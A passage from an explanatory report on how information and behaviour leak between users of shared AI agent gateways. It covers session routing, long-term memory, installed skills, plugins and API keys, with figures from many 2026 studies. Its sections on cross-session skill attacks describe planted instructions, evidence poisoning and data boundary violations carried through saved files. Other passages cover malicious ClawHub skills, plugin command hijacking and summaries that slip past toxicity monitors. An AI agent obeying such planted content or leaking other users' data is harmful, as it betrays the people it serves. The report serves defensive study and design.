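The exact rates probably don't carry over to current systems. The models date from 2024, and their leak rates in messages ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. A smaller test of four agent frameworks found rates of only 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks included in the main experiment, but in their own breakdown, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without any attack, about as often as with one. Ordinary delegation was therefore enough to cause most of these leaks, and the difference must come from something else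 in the set-up. Messages leaked more often than final answers for every model and in every domain, so that finding is more reliable than the exact rates.

In a separate set of tasks without attacks, a filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced final-answer leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%. The researchers then built an interceptor, code that removes unneeded fields from messages and memory before the other agent receives them. On 120 tasks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

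This supports the case for putting controls in code outside the model. But the interceptor relied on a list that experts had prepared for the benchmark, showing which fields each task needed. The firm would have to decide for itself what information a sub-agent needs to book a train or move a meeting.

### One gateway per tenant

OpenClaw's trust model calls for separate gateways when tenants don't trust each other. Its experimental `openclaw fleet` command creates these gateways, known as cells. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting*, each cell runs in a hardened container with its own stored state, logins, workspace, messaging accounts and access token. Each cell also has its own network, so the containers can't contact each other directly.

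Cells don't share a message router. A tenant's messages arrive through bridges inside that tenant's cell, so a mistake in a session key can't put them into another tenant's history. If the firm moved the finance agent to its own cell, the office agent could no longer search the payroll discussion, however broadly the operator had set its session tools. Alice's hospital letter would still be exposed to Bob, because they both use the office agent. Protecting the letter with cells would require a separate cell for each person.

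Separate gateways require a full installation for every tenant. OpenClaw's *Fleet* lists default limits of 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes per cell, so ten tenants could use up to 20 GB. Someone has to set up model logins and messaging accounts in each cell and upgrade the cells one by one. If a new version fails to start properly within about a minute, the upgrade command restores the old container. The finance and office agents would also no longer be able to exchange messages through the gateway.

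Ordinary containers on one machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw could let one tenant reach another. For riskier work, OpenClaw suggests stronger container systems, such as gVisor or Kata Containers, or small virtual machines. For hostile tenants, or tenants who don't trust the same administrator, it recommends separate virtual or physical machines with separate administration. None of these options filters outgoing traffic by itself, so a cell can still send data to the internet unless the operator adds network rules.

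### Google Cloud's shared hub

Google Cloud describes a different arrangement for companies whose business units each need their own agents. Each unit is a tenant with its own cloud project, but all users enter through the same hub. The hub checks the user's identity, looks up the right tenant in a registry and passes the request to that tenant's agent. An access policy attached to the agent's identity prevents the agent from using other tenants' resources.

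Because of the common entrance, a wrong entry in the registry could send a user to another tenant's agent, a risk that OpenClaw's cells avoid. As a second check, the agent in Google's design verifies that the user has permission to access data before retrieving it. OpenClaw has no such check behind its session keys.

Tenants can also share tool servers, which connect agents to other systems. A shared server saves each business unit from running its own, but it must receive the user's identity with every request and check that user's rights. If an agent passed on its own identity instead, the server could not identify the user. Google recommends separate servers for data that needs restrictive access, but it also lists human resources systems among the uses for shared ones. A separate server seems safer for payroll.

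Sharing model endpoints, the addresses through which agents call a model, saves money too. Tenants then draw on the same usage quota, so one busy tenant can slow down the others unless the operator sets a limit for each. The slowdown doesn't reveal anyone's data.

### What separate gateways still have in common

In both designs, tenants still share a layer of administration. According to OpenClaw, every tenant has to trust both the person who runs the cells and the machine that hosts them. An administrator can read a cell's files, see its access token through Docker and replace its software. In Google's design, a central project handles permissions, logging and monitoring for all tenants. If the operator records prompts and replies there, the logs combine text that the separate projects kept apart, so access to the logs needs to be controlled as carefully as access to the agents.

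Tenants may also get their skills and tools from one source. Docker mounts a shared skills folder in its sandboxes for supported agents. The folder is read-only by default, so an agent in one sandbox can't alter a skill for the others. But a faulty skill there can still reach all of them. Similarly, one mistaken approval in Google's registry of approved tools could affect every business unit that uses the tool.

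Information can pass between separate gateways through a shared account on an outside service. Suppose the firm gives its finance and office agents separate cells, then connects both to the mailbox office@firm.example with the same login. When the finance agent receives a payroll query there, the office agent can find it by searching the mailbox on Bob's behalf. Neither gateway has read the other's files, and both have used a login that the operator gave them. OpenClaw warns against sharing credentials across tenants, but a container can't detect whether someone else also uses the mailbox it connects to.

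## Long-term memory shared between sessions

Suppose the firm has given Alice and Bob separate sessions and containers, and has stopped the office agent from searching across them. Both still use the same agent, which has a long-term memory of notes that it saves in one session and uses in later ones. On Monday Alice writes, "I'm at the hospital this Thursday morning, so please don't book anything." The agent saves "Hospital on Thursday mornings, no meetings." The note doesn't record that the appointment is Alice's, that it was for one week only, or which conversation it came from.

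### How an agent writes and summarises a note

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents write notes when a user tells them to, but also when they summarise a conversation, observe something during their work or receive a memory from another agent.

Such an observation may come from a file that nobody meant to discuss. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests this by planting private facts in neutrally named files in an agent's working folder, such as a half-completed loan application called `form.txt`. The researchers track whether the agent opens the file and whether the fact then reaches the memory writer, the user's own store or another user's store. People differ about what is private, so the researchers use each person's survey answers to decide what counts. For the same reason, a memory writer can't apply one list of sensitive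 topics to everybody.

Some systems let a model decide. In *AIM* (2026), the model keeps preferences, personal requests and private conversations private, and makes a note public if it is "explicitly marked as shared or beneficial to all". Alice's note fits neither rule well, because everyone who plans meetings benefits from knowing when she is away, but not why.

Ordinary working notes can also leak confidential information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that learns methods from one researcher's crystallography experiments and writes them into a playbook for the whole group. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal unpublished research.

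Summarising can also change what a note claims. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Mao and colleagues in which stored notes sometimes made a claim sound more certain than the user had. A note can also describe the wrong person. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives an example in which the system filed a friend's stroke under the user's own health. If Bob told the agent about Alice's hospital visit, the agent could similarly record the visit as Bob's. Even a correct note would belong to Bob and be about Alice, so letting people read only their own notes would not protect her.

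### Files loaded whole and pooled retrieval

A saved note can reach a later session in two main ways. First, OpenClaw's gateway can put an agent's entire memory file into the prompt. If Alice's note is in that file, the model receives it with every question Bob asks, whether or not it is relevant. This exposes the note often, but predictably, because an operator can open the file and see which notes Bob's turn will include.

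Other systems use pooled retrieval. They put everyone's notes into one database and convert each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a request arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the few notes whose embeddings are closest. Bob's question "Can I have an hour with Alice on Thursday?" is close to the note about Thursday mornings and meetings, so the note may enter his prompt. His question about the printer probably won't retrieve it. Whether Alice's note leaks depends on Bob's wording and on how close the other notes are to his request, so an operator can't tell by reading the database.

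*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes the weakness to using similarity, rather than an explicit policy, to decide which notes a search may return. A customer-support agent can then retrieve billing notes intended only for finance agents.

Mudgal and colleagues studied this path in *MemLeak* (October 2026). Lin and colleagues report that the *MemLeak* experiments, which used synthetic users, traced disclosures to pooled searches that returned another user's entries. Any of three fixes could block the path: dividing the store, filtering the search by ownership, or checking who owns the retrieved text. Similarity search can therefore be safe between users if a separate step first determines whose notes are eligible. But all three fixes rely on the recorded owner being correct, and none would stop Bob from retrieving his own note about Alice.

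### Why deleting a note may not remove the information

If Alice notices the note and tells the agent to forget it, deleting the entry can still leave copies in transcripts, summaries, search indexes and other stores. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial agents in about 3,800 multi-turn sessions. Complete deletion greatly reduced leakage, but all five still leaked some information afterwards.

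Information can also survive in notes about other things. A different study called *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested deletion within one user's own data. When asked directly about a deleted fact, systems that had actually erased the text revealed it less than 1% of the time. But the researchers recovered 18.3% of deleted facts from other text that the system had kept, and 12.0% from photographs attached to other facts. In one case, a model inferred a deleted preference for diving in warm water from pictures that included a dive watch and a coral reef. Alice's train booking to the clinic could allow a similar inference.

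More thorough deletion can destroy a lot of useful memory, but less is lost when the agent writes small, separate notes. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records every source the memory writer could see when it produced a note. Deleting a source makes all the notes derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns made 73.0% of the derived notes unreadable when the writer had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had processed four turns at a time. A question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn notes.

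### Reasonable notes that produce wrong answers

The leaks so far are mostly disclosures. Shared memory can also cause contamination, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured how often this happens when every user means well. They looked for cases in which an agent takes a convention that was right for one user and applies it to another. They distinguish three types:

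- In semantic contamination, the agent inherits a meaning. One user says that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent later uses that meaning for a user who wants the calendar year.
- In transformation contamination, it inherits a way of processing data, such as rounding costs to whole numbers.
- In procedural contamination, it inherits a way of working. One user agrees that messages with links are usually automated and should not count, and the agent then leaves them out of another user's ranking of who posts most.

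The researchers used two kinds of shared state. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital records and retrieves earlier questions, background knowledge and solutions from a memory bank. They tested it on two medical databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. MURMUR simulates an assistant in a Slack workspace where the full history is visible across users, so the shared history works more like a file loaded in full. Both agents used GPT-4o.

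For each test, the researchers wrote a source conversation with a sensible convention and chose up to three related tasks for a later user. They kept only tasks that the agent solved without the source conversation. They then ran each task with and without that conversation in the shared state, three times per pair, and counted the runs in which the conversation changed the result.

They also tested a cleaning step, in which a model rewrites each interaction before it enters memory, keeping the facts and the solution but removing personal preferences and local conventions. If the model can't separate the two safely, it saves nothing. The table gives contamination rates before and after cleaning.

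| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

The overall rates without cleaning were 59.6%, 70.7% and 57.4%, which match the 57 to 71% in the paper's abstract. They measure how often an agent misapplies a convention when it has a good opportunity, not how often requests to a shared agent go wrong in general. Yang and colleagues designed all 34 conventions to cause an error if the agent reused them, and paired them with tasks where reuse was likely. The samples are small, with at most 99 runs for MIMIC-III, 126 for eICU and 81 for Slack.

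Cleaning worked well on Slack because the convention existed only as words in the conversation, so removing them left the agent nothing to copy. EHRAgent's memory also contains code, and the cleaner removed the description of a convention without fully removing the convention from the code. For instance, a rounding rule may survive as a single `ROUND` call in a saved query. The agent then reuses the query as a template and rounds the next user's figures.

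How much survives depends on how heavily the agent relies on the old code. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its queries join at least three, so the agent copies more of the old code and inherits more from it. Yang and colleagues think a code-level cleaner could in principle find a single function call or condition. A procedural convention is harder to remove, because it can shape the order of the joins and the structure of the whole program.

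The user often can't see that something has gone wrong. On eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, 41% of failures gave no answer, which alerts the user. The firm would face the same problem if the finance agent saved a query it had written for one of Alice's reports, which excluded unpaid invoices, and then reused it for a colleague who wanted a total that included them.

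### Summaries that keep the effect but not the words

A cleaner may also run too late. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) simulated online discussions in which the first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive. The later agents had neutral instructions and read a running summary of the discussion and the message they were answering. An automatic classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a toxic message.

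In 200 pairs of discussions, every summary scored below the threshold, including those of hostile exchanges, so a monitor using that threshold would have passed them all. Yet later replies scored an average of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The summaries of hostile exchanges left out the insults but still conveyed that people had been quarreling.

Part of that difference could come from the message each agent was answering. When the agents saw only the summary, the difference fell from 0.140 to 0.097, so the summary alone had an effect. Rewriting the finished summary left a difference of 0.086. Removing or rewriting toxic messages before the summariser read them reduced the difference to less than 0.001.

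These results are for GPT-4o mini. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap without any cleaning was only 0.015, so its size varies a lot between models. The experiment measured tone rather than facts or conventions, but the mechanism probably extends to those, because a filter that searches for Alice's original words will miss a summary that says "avoid Thursdays, she has treatment". Cleaning should therefore happen before summarising, while the record still shows who said what and under which conditions. An attacker can also plant text in memory, and would have good reason to choose wording that survives a summary.

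### Facts that reach the wrong colleague

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, measured disclosure within teams that share an agent system. Their 265 synthetic scenarios include assigning work, scheduling events and discharging hospital patients. Each fact is labeled with whether the task requires it and which users are allowed to know it. An appropriateness violation occurs when the system passes on a fact the task doesn't require, and a visibility violation occurs when any fact reaches a user who isn't allowed to know it. Every task can be solved correctly without either violation.

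In one of their examples, which is almost Alice's case, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment. Models are bad at separating the two. When GPT-5.6-Sol worked as a single agent with access to everything, it passed on only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed.

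The researchers checked the information gathered for the final output, the messages between agents, and the memory. To test the effect of memory, they gave each agent in a system with one GPT-5.6-Sol agent per user a private store and access to a common one. The agents then found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. Under the strictest prompt, appropriateness violations in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, so an audit of messages alone would have recorded an improvement in privacy. But the agents were sending fewer messages because they could look things up in memory, and total visibility violations rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%.

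A visibility violation in memory means that a user's agent can read the fact, though the user may not have seen it. The researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run, so a single run would give lower rates. People don't fully agree on who should know what, and human annotators matched the benchmark's visibility labels in 80.6% of cases. The increase is still large, and it happened even though each agent had a private store it could have used instead.

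### Separate stores and ownership filters

The simplest remedy is to give each user a separate store. A search on Bob's behalf then covers only his notes, so it can't return Alice's. The firm loses almost nothing by doing this. With OpenClaw's memory file, separation is hard to avoid because an ordinary text file has no reliable record of who owns each line. The operator would need a separate agent workspace, or at least a separate memory file, for each person.

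Giving each user a separate collection adds more overhead as the number of users grows. *RedMem-Store* (2026) describes the memory service of RedNote, a social media platform, which has to manage memories for 400 million people. Each person's collection would need its own indexes, settings and log of changes. Putting everyone's memories into one collection avoids that overhead, but every search then needs a filter on the user ID. Some databases offer a compromise. Milvus, for example, distributes users over a fixed number of partitions. This speeds up searches, but they still need the filter because several users share each partition.

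Filtering memory by ID only works if the ID is right. OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, whose chat memory used a default conversation ID that could let one user's data reach another unless developers replaced it. OpenClaw's `main` setting has a similar effect on direct messages. Recording the right owner matters even more if a note contains a login, the subject of *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026).

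The filter also has to distinguish between users, not just agents. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes a system whose code lets an agent see a note only if the agent owns it or the note is marked as shared. A note with a missing or malformed mark counts as private. In 450 tests with fully private notes, the system exposed none. But on the firm's gateway, the office agent would own Alice's note and could retrieve it while working for Bob. The system also stores a user ID, but this rule doesn't check it.

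Lin and colleagues propose a requirement that avoids this mistake:

R(q, p, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : p ∈ scope(m)}

Here R is the set of notes that a search returns, q is the question, p is the party asking, M is the whole memory, and scope(m) is the set of parties allowed to read note m. If only Alice is in a note's scope and p is Bob, the search must leave the note out, however well it matches his question. The gateway must set p to Bob, not to the office agent that runs the search for him.

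### Labels and access rules for shared notes

A scope can cover more than one person, so a team can keep private and shared notes in the same store. Each item then needs a label that stays with it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed operating system for agents, tags incoming content with its origin, time, trust level and any warnings. The tag remains when the content becomes a memory, and an agent can retrieve only items whose labels are compatible with its own identity and clearance.

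AgentKernel makes these checks outside the model, but its labels identify only the agent that produced a memory, so the firm would have to add the user. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the checks fail if the agent can reach the store another way. An unsandboxed OpenClaw agent can do so through the shell. The support for AgentKernel comes from its design and a security analysis, whereas the rule with no exposures in 450 tests has at least some experimental support.

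Labels are much weaker if the system only shows them to the model. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a shared memory that named the user behind each preference. The prompt told the model to follow the current user's preferences and treat other people's as weak hints. Models still applied the wrong ones. In coding tasks, they adopted another user's naming convention and broke the current user's rule. In service tasks, they misapplied preferences such as another user's liking for business-class flights.

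A summary that combines several notes needs a label too. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), "a shared write must narrow or preserve scope, never silently widen it". Under this rule, if a summary combines a note that only Alice may read with one that the whole firm may read, only Alice may read the summary. If it combines a note that only Alice may read with one that only Bob may read, nobody may read it. Strict labels therefore make long summaries of mixed material almost useless to a team, which is another reason to write small notes.

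### Why a team cannot simply partition everything

The firm could avoid most of these difficulties by giving everyone only a private memory, but then Bob would have to teach the office agent that the large meeting room has no projector, even though Alice taught it last month. If Alice later learned that the projector was back, Bob's memory would still be wrong. Zou and colleagues observe that teams without a safe shared memory fall back on separate stores and reconcile them by hand.

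PiSAs gives an idea of how much separating memory reduces what agents can find, although it divided the data among agents as well as the memory. With GPT-5.6-Sol and no memory, a single agent with access to all the data found 97.0% of the facts it needed. When each user had an agent with only that user's data, the figure fell to 53.9%. Appropriateness violations also fell, from 24.8% to 9.2%, but Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of partitioning to agents sharing less information overall.

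The firm would do better to keep notes private by default and let people publish selected facts. Alice could publish "unavailable this Thursday until noon" with her name and an expiry date, and keep the reason in her own store. Gupta and colleagues found that violations fell substantially when they gave the model a version of each fact without the private details, along with a warning about what was private. They call this an idealised condition, because somebody has to know in advance what is safe to share. Alice knows this about her own appointment, but she would still have to write the public version. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) adds that the boundaries must also hold when the system merges, publishes, deletes or audits notes, so a filter on searches is not enough.

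A note that was published deliberately can still contaminate other sessions. For example, a rule that "last year" means the past 12 months contains no secret, and everyone in the firm may be allowed to read it, but it's wrong for a report on the calendar year. Yang and colleagues suggest recording the user and task for which a convention was valid, checking it again before another user's task relies on it, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old program. These steps would use up some of the time that shared memory saves.

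## Installed skills and what they carry from one session to another

Suppose Alice and Bob now have separate histories and memories. Alice installs a skill that contains her rules for booking train tickets, so she doesn't have to keep explaining them. The skill contains none of her messages or notes, but the office agent may follow her rules the next time it books a train for Bob.

### Where a skill goes when someone installs it

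A skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which holds a name, a description and instructions in prose. The folder may also contain scripts and reference material. OpenClaw users can install skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry, from a Git repository or from a local folder. According to OpenClaw's *Skills* (November 2026), the install command puts a skill in one agent's workspace, where only that agent can see it. The `--global` option puts it in a folder that all agents on the gateway share.

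If two skills have the same name, OpenClaw loads the one from the highest-ranking location. It normally takes the name from `SKILL.md` rather than from the folder.

| Rank | Location | Agents that see the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `skills` in the agent's workspace | That agent |
| 2 | `.agents/skills` in the workspace | That agent |
| 3 | `~/.agents/skills` in the home folder | All agents that use the default state folder |
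| 4 | The shared folder, normally `~/.openclaw/skills` | All agents on the gateway |
| 5 | Skills that the agent has written itself | That agent |
| 6 | Skills shipped with OpenClaw | All agents, apart from a few reserved for a system agent |
| 7 | Extra folders and skills that come with plugins | All agents on the gateway |

This order lets a team adapt a general skill for one agent, but it can also keep a correction from reaching that agent. If the office agent has its own copy of a skill called `travel` and the operator fixes the shared copy, the office agent keeps using its own copy without the fix. OpenClaw logs a warning when a workspace skill overrides one that shipped with the program, but only an informational message when it overrides one from the shared folder.

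### When the model sees a skill

When a session starts, the gateway takes a snapshot of the skills available to the agent, leaving out those that can't run, for example because a program is missing. It then writes a catalogue of these skills into the system prompt, with each skill's name, description and location. Each entry takes up about 97 characters plus the length of those fields. If the catalogue gets too long, OpenClaw first shortens or drops descriptions and then leaves out whole skills, which the agent can still find with a search tool.

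The model receives a skill's instructions only when it reads `SKILL.md`. It may read the file because the skill's description seems to fit the task, or because the user has named the skill, as in `$travel`. When the model chooses based on the description, one that is too broad can bring the skill into conversations where it doesn't belong.

The skills can also change during a conversation, so Bob can finish one under different instructions than he started with. By default, the gateway watches the skill folders, and existing sessions pick up an edited skill on their next turn. With the watcher off, installing or updating a skill through OpenClaw still triggers a refresh.

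On a shared gateway, people with their own sign-in profiles can keep personal skill libraries. OpenClaw saves every edit as a new revision that nobody can alter, and a session keeps its selected revision until someone explicitly refreshes it. A Telegram sender doesn't count as a profile, so Bob would have to sign in to the gateway to have his own library.

### What the catalogue gives away

Suppose the managers ask Alice to work out what redundancies would cost. She installs a skill called `redundancy-pay` with `--global` and uses it only with the finance agent. Then Bob asks the office agent what it can do, and its answer mentions redundancy calculations. Bob hasn't seen any of Alice's messages or files, but he can guess what she is working on.

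This disclosure reveals less than a leaked transcript, but it is more constant because the gateway puts the catalogue into every prompt. Bob can get it by asking an ordinary question. If the skill's instructions contain client names or approval limits, the agent can reveal those too. OpenClaw warns users not to store secrets in skills used in a shared session.

A skill's author can set `disable-model-invocation` to keep the skill out of the model's normal prompt. If users can call the skill themselves, its name still appears in the list they pick skills from.

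### How one person's skill changes another person's answers

To save herself some typing, Alice puts a travel skill in the office agent's workspace. The skill includes the rule "avoid trains that arrive before ten". When Bob asks the agent for a train to a nine o'clock meeting in another city, it may offer him one that arrives too late. Alice's skill has then contaminated his session, although she didn't intend it to.

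Skills can carry information between sessions even when nobody installs them, because OpenClaw's Skill Workshop lets an agent write skills based on its own work. According to OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, a person had to approve each draft before it took effect. By November, changes took effect immediately, with an announcement and a way to undo them. A procedure that the agent learns while working for Alice can now reach Bob before anyone has reviewed it. OpenClaw doesn't pass these learned skills to other agents, but that doesn't protect people who share an agent.

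Shared sessions have a similar effect. If Bob joins or takes over a session that Alice started, the session keeps the library skills it already had.

These effects are hard to predict because a prose instruction has no fixed scope. A function runs only when other code calls it, and a programmer can search for those calls. An operator can list the sessions where a skill is available, but not the answers it will change. For example, the model might apply "round amounts to whole euros" to one travel estimate, to all expense reports or to every figure in the rest of the conversation. Adding "only for travel" clarifies the intent, but no code enforces the limit. Once the model has read the file, the text can also remain in the session's history and influence unrelated requests.

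### Names that stay bound to old behaviour

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies hidden state that remains after an agent's session ends. Wang defines a persistent semantic entity as having a name bound to some behaviour, an event that activates the entity, and a route by which it spreads to other tools, agents or sessions.

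In AutoGPT, an early agent program, a malicious plugin could register its own code under the name of a legitimate command. The registration survived a restart, and when the agent next used the command, the attacker's code ran instead. The log showed a successful tool call. AutoGPT's developers fixed this in 2023.

Wang tested 20 models from nine families with false facts, preferences, instructions and personas. Each test covered ten turns, with ten runs per condition, and another model judged the answers. Contamination rates ranged from 20% to 100% across the models, but the rate was 0% without name binding.

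How long the contamination lasted depended on its type. On Llama 3.1 8B, false facts had disappeared by the tenth turn in all ten runs, while preferences and instructions were still present in all ten. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The results for personas are unclear because the abstract of *Persistent Semantic Entities* lists them among the types that persisted without decay, but Wang's conference slides show a drop from nine runs to one. In a chain of five agents, contamination with a preference grew from 25% to 75%.

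The 0% result comes from controlled scenarios built around these mechanisms, so it doesn't show that protecting names would stop all contamination. In Yang and colleagues' Slack tests, conventions spread through ordinary conversation without any registered name. Still, the 0% result suggests that an operator should check what each name refers to. In OpenClaw, a new workspace skill called `travel` takes the place of the shared one, but a user who types `$travel` sees the same name as before.

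Wang also tried to remove the contamination afterwards. Asking a model to check itself within the same conversation did not help. A check in a fresh context, without the contaminated text, reduced contamination by 20% to 79% in eight models, with a median of about 37%. The fresh-context check worked less well for preferences than for facts, because a model can't use general knowledge to check whether Bob likes early trains.

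### How a plugin differs from a skill

Plugins run inside the gateway process, so they can affect Bob's turn even if the model hasn't opened any files. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, they register tools, web routes, background services and hooks (functions that let them intervene in a turn) in a central registry that the rest of OpenClaw reads.

A plugin can do more damage than a skill that contains only text, but part of what it can do is easier to check. The command `openclaw plugins inspect` lists what a plugin has registered, which gives a tester a starting point. The list is incomplete because code inside the gateway can read files or memory with the gateway's rights without registering anything.

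The operator has to restart the gateway after changing a plugin's code, while an edited skill can reach running sessions on their next turn. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises operators to treat both plugins and skill folders as trusted code and to limit who can change the folders. An office agent with unrestricted shell access could probably write to its own skill folder, so anyone who can steer that agent could add a skill.

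### How long a skill's keys are available, and to whom

A skill that uses an outside service often needs an API key, which the operator can store under the skill's name in the gateway's configuration. When a run begins, OpenClaw works out which skills the agent may use and copies their keys and other variables into the environment of the host process. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program restores the old environment when the run ends.

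A key is therefore available for only one turn at a time, but the configuration assigns it to a skill, not to a person. If Alice supplies her own key for an expenses service, the agent will also use it when Bob asks about expenses.

OpenClaw sets the environment variables before it builds the prompt, so before the model has chosen a skill. A script in the travel skill may be able to read the key for the expenses skill, even if nobody has mentioned expenses. Turns from different sessions can also overlap. All code in a process normally shares one environment, so a command that runs for Bob might read a key that OpenClaw set for Alice's turn. Whether this happens depends on how OpenClaw passes the environment to each command.

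If a workspace skill replaces a shared skill with the same name, it probably also gets the settings that the operator wrote for the shared one. OpenClaw also doesn't overwrite a variable that already exists in the process, so if an operator gives a skill a key with limited rights, the skill could still run with a more powerful key that the gateway already had under the same variable name.

The one-turn limit applies only to keys on the host. A key the operator adds to a sandbox container stays there after the turn ends.

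### Files that a later session trusts

A skill can also affect later sessions through the files it produces. Suppose Alice uses a skill that goes through invoices and saves the status of each in a spreadsheet. A week later, Bob asks which invoices are ready for payment, and another skill reads the spreadsheet. His session has none of Alice's history, but its answer depends on her file. That answer can be wrong even if neither skill is malicious. For example, the first skill may mark an invoice "checked" when only its totals have been verified, and the second may treat "checked" as approved for payment.

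Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, tested what happens when an attacker controls both skills. They built 30 business tasks with two stages, such as summarising customer support records in one session and submitting the summary in the next. Between the sessions they reset the conversation, the container and the home directory, and kept only the workspace. They combined each task with three kinds of attack:

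- In instruction propagation, the agent saves an extra action in the file during the first session and carries it out in the second.
- In a data boundary violation, the file includes data that the second task has no permission to use, such as private records among public ones.
- In evidence poisoning, the file contains a false statement, for instance that a fault is resolved when there is only a workaround.

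The researchers placed each attack in the first skill's instructions, its code or its other files, which gave 270 cases. They ran every case once on each of seven models, using Codex CLI, Gemini CLI or Claude Code, and no human approved the tool calls.

The attacks succeeded in 46.7% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 77.4% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Some attacks succeeded without following the planned route, for example because the harm had already happened in the first session. The rates were 35.6% to 61.1% when counting only attacks that worked through the saved file as planned, which is the better measure of leakage between sessions.

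In about four out of five successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task. In those cases, Bob would get his payment list and have no obvious reason to look further.

Evidence poisoning followed the planned route most often, in 61.0% of runs, compared with 49.5% for instruction propagation and 40.0% for data boundary violations. Liao and colleagues suggest that a false statement works well because it doesn't have to contain a malicious request. A filter for suspicious commands would miss it. Attacks in code succeeded more often overall than attacks in instructions, though not with every model. A script can write the false statement without the model first having to accept a bad instruction.

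The main limitation is that both skills were malicious. The second directed the agent to rely on the planted content, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same file would mislead an agent using a harmless skill. An attacker would have to get two skills installed on the firm's gateway, which is a real obstacle, although Alice could install one and Bob the other without either seeing the connection.

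### A guard for saved files

Liao and colleagues also built a defence called SkillRelayGuard. After a session, a separate model works out which skills influenced which files, and the guard stores this record where the agent can't edit it. When a later session opens one of the files, the guard adds a note about the file's origin and the limits of what the user has authorised. Before the agent acts through a monitored tool, a reviewing model compares the request with the user's task and the original material. The agent must consider the review but can still go ahead.

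In tests with three of the seven models, each running in a different agent program, the guard cut successful attacks from 69.5% to 10.9%, and those that followed the planned route from 54.8% to 10.0%. The share of completed tasks rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. The researchers also tested the guard's parts separately with GPT-5.3-Codex:

| Protection | Attack succeeded | Attack followed the planned route | Tasks completed |
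|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 61.1% | 85.6% |
| Note about the file's origin | 73.3% | 58.5% | 93.3% |
| Review before acting | 25.9% | 24.8% | 95.2% |
| Both | 17.4% | 17.0% | 90.4% |

The note alone made little difference. This fits the experiments on shared memory in which models applied other people's preferences even though labels showed whose they were. The review accounted for most of the effect, probably because it examined a particular action when that action mattered.

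The guard took an average of 91.5 seconds per case, or 40.2% of the total running time. The firm might accept this delay for payments but not for booking a room. The results also call for caution because GPT-5.4 served as both the guard's reviewer and the judge of whether attacks succeeded, so the two could share blind spots. All the test cases also contained an attack, so they don't show how often the guard would interfere with ordinary work.

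### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers have had little trouble publishing harmful skills. In a June 2026 review of early findings, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported that Bitdefender had found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks after the platform's release, and that Koi Security had documented 341 malicious skills. ClawHub responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal and ClawScan.

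Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs. Another included a file so large that scanners were likely to skip it. The other two used the agent to make money for their publishers. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

In *Trust No Skill*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) checked the code and instructions of 49,943 skills across the whole registry against their stated behavior. They found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of the skills, and traced 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to oversights such as poor documentation. They flagged 2,490 skills, or 5.0%, for combinations of steps that could form an attack, such as reading a password and then sending data out.

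Wu and colleagues' 5.0% and Bitdefender's 17% aren't directly comparable. The 5.0% is the share of skills in the whole registry that need review, not the share confirmed as attacks. The 17% covers only the skills Bitdefender analysed, and it predates ClawHub's scans. Neither figure shows how many harmful skills ClawHub holds now. Each harmful skill can do more damage on a shared gateway. If Bob installs one with `--global`, the finance agent can load it too.

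### Allowlists, fixed versions, signing and scanning

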